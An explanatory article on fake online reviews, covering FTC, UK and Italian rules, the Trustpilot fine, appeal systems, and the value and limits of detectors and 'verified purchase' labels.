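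The law firm FBT Gibbons explains in *FTC's New Rule on Consumer Reviews* that the FTC's ban on fake reviews applies whether a person or an AI wrote them. The ban covers reviews by people who don't exist and reviews that misrepresent a customer's experience. It doesn't cover a review by an honest customer who asked a chatbot to correct her English, so correctly identifying her review as machine-written doesn't show that she broke the rule. The FTC is concerned about AI mainly because of scale. ZwillGen, another law firm, quotes the agency's warning that AI tools can produce large numbers of realistic fakes "quickly and cheaply".

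Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations of the FTC's fake review rule, of up to $53,088 each according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). The penalties are aimed at those who write, buy or sell fake reviews, not at sites that fail to detect them. Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Issues FAQs on the "Fake Review" Rule* reports FTC guidance that a business isn't liable for merely hosting fake reviews it didn't write or buy, and needn't investigate whether the reviews it hosts are fake.

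A detector's score would be weak evidence in an enforcement case, because it doesn't show who commissioned a review or what they knew. Payment records and messages to brokers are much better evidence. Enforcement can also start with a letter. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gives the recipient five business days to name whoever is in charge of its review policies and describe how it will comply.

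### Duties to look for fakes in Britain and Italy

British law puts more responsibility on the site. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required businesses that publish customer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, according to Business Quarter. The duty also covers reviews that hide a commercial incentive, and applies to ordinary shops as well as specialist review sites.

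"Reasonable and proportionate" doesn't specify a recall or a false positive rate. A small shop might meet the standard by matching reviews to orders, while a large platform would presumably need to do much more. Under a legal duty, a missed fake can bring a penalty as well as mislead customers, so a site may lower its threshold for removing reviews. It will then remove more honest reviews unless it also improves its evidence.

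Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026, partly for not checking adequately whether reviews were authentic, even when it labelled them "verified" (Italian Competition Authority, *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice*, 2026). The authority also found that Trustpilot's invitation tools let businesses choose which customers to ask for a review, and that the company had not given consumers proper access to information about how the platform works and what businesses pay for. One of the provisions the authority cited implements an EU ban on saying that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check.

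No fake-review detector can solve the problem of sellers choosing which customers to invite to write reviews. If a kettle seller invites only its 100 happiest customers, every review may be genuine, but the average rating will still be misleadingly high.

Trustpilot rejected the findings and said it would appeal. It said it bans selective invitations, and that in 2025 it took action against 454 paying businesses and ended the subscriptions of 121 for selective invitations or fake reviews. It also said that paying businesses in Italy had an average score of 4.39, compared with 4.40 for active businesses that don't pay, and that it removed the same share of one-star reviews, 15%, from paid and free profiles worldwide.

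These figures are some evidence that businesses can't buy a better score. They don't resolve the complaint about authenticity, because equal removal rates could come from equally good checks or equally poor ones. The averages also don't rule out an effect from selective invitations. Companies with unhappy customers may be more likely to pay for help, and selective invitations could then raise their scores to the level of everyone else's.

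The authority has also drafted guidelines for businesses that publish reviews. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the guidelines recommend verifying reviews, keeping them traceable and looking for anomalies, and let businesses adapt these measures to the type of service.

### Appeals

An appeal gives a site evidence that its detector never had. If the site accuses a customer of inventing a hotel stay, the customer can send a receipt or a booking number. Disproving an accusation of using a chatbot is harder, because few people keep drafts of a 30-word review. The people most likely to need to appeal such an accusation include second-language writers and others whose style detectors tend to misclassify.

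The site also has to tell reviewers when it removes their reviews, since people can't contest a removal they don't know about. The EU's Digital Services Act requires sites to give users reasons for removing their posts. Larger platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after a removal and may not let software alone decide them.

A low number of successful appeals doesn't prove that a detector is accurate, because most people won't bother to appeal the removal of a two-sentence review. If one in ten honest customers appeals to the site that removed 990 fake and 445 genuine reviews, and the site always decides correctly, it will restore about 45 reviews. That is only 3% of its removals, although 31% of them were wrong.

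Yelp doesn't allow staff to override its recommendation software for an individual review. This prevents a business from persuading an employee to hide criticism, but employees also can't restore an honest review that the software has wrongly classed as "not recommended". A better arrangement might let staff who have no connection to sales correct mistakes, and keep a record of each change.

Businesses also need a way to dispute reviews, since a rival may attack them with fake ones or a stranger may demand money to take down false complaints. Tripadvisor's users disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024, and the site removed 28% of them, or about 68,000. The removals show that some reviews that broke the rules had passed the earlier checks. The other 72% may have stayed up because the disputes were attempts to remove honest criticism, or because nobody could prove them. These figures cover only reviews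 that were still online, so they don't show how often Tripadvisor restored a review it had removed.

### Checking that the reviewer bought the product

A shop can compare each review with its order records and label it a "verified purchase" if they match. A match is evidence about the reviewer's experience that analyzing the text can't provide. The check also makes fakes more expensive.

A seller might spend $10 to make and ship a $30 kettle. To get a fake review, the seller has a paid buyer order the kettle, refunds the full price, and pays an agent $5. The shop takes a 15% commission, so the seller receives $25.50 and spends $45, and the review costs $19.50. If the shop didn't require a purchase, the seller could have a chatbot write the review and would need only an account to post it.

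A "verified purchase" label is useful evidence, but its absence is a poor reason to remove a review. Suppose that 80% of genuine reviewers and 50% of fake ones have a matching order, on a site where 11% of reviews are fake. Then 7% of the verified reviews are fake, compared with 24% of the unverified ones. If the site removed every unverified review, most of those it removed would be honest ones by people who had received the product as a present or bought it elsewhere.

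Platforms should also label a review "verified" only if somebody has checked it. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Online reviews, Antitrust launches investigation into Trustpilot*, when the Italian authority opened its case, it objected that Trustpilot automatically gave the label to reviews collected through its invitation tools, even without objective evidence of a purchase. That would let a business vouch for its own reviewers.

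Order records don't expose a staged purchase, because the order is real and the seller refunds the buyer outside the shop. Osborne notes that some sellers also offer reviewers a commission. Order records also don't expose brushing, in which the seller places the orders itself.

A site usually has to infiltrate the scheme to find the refund. Tripadvisor's investigators pose as brokers, wait for a recruit to post a first paid review, and use its data to find the same person's earlier reviews. Yelp infiltrates online groups where people trade reviews. In 2025 it sent more than 1,020 reports about such activity to other platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, which removed content in response to 60% of them.
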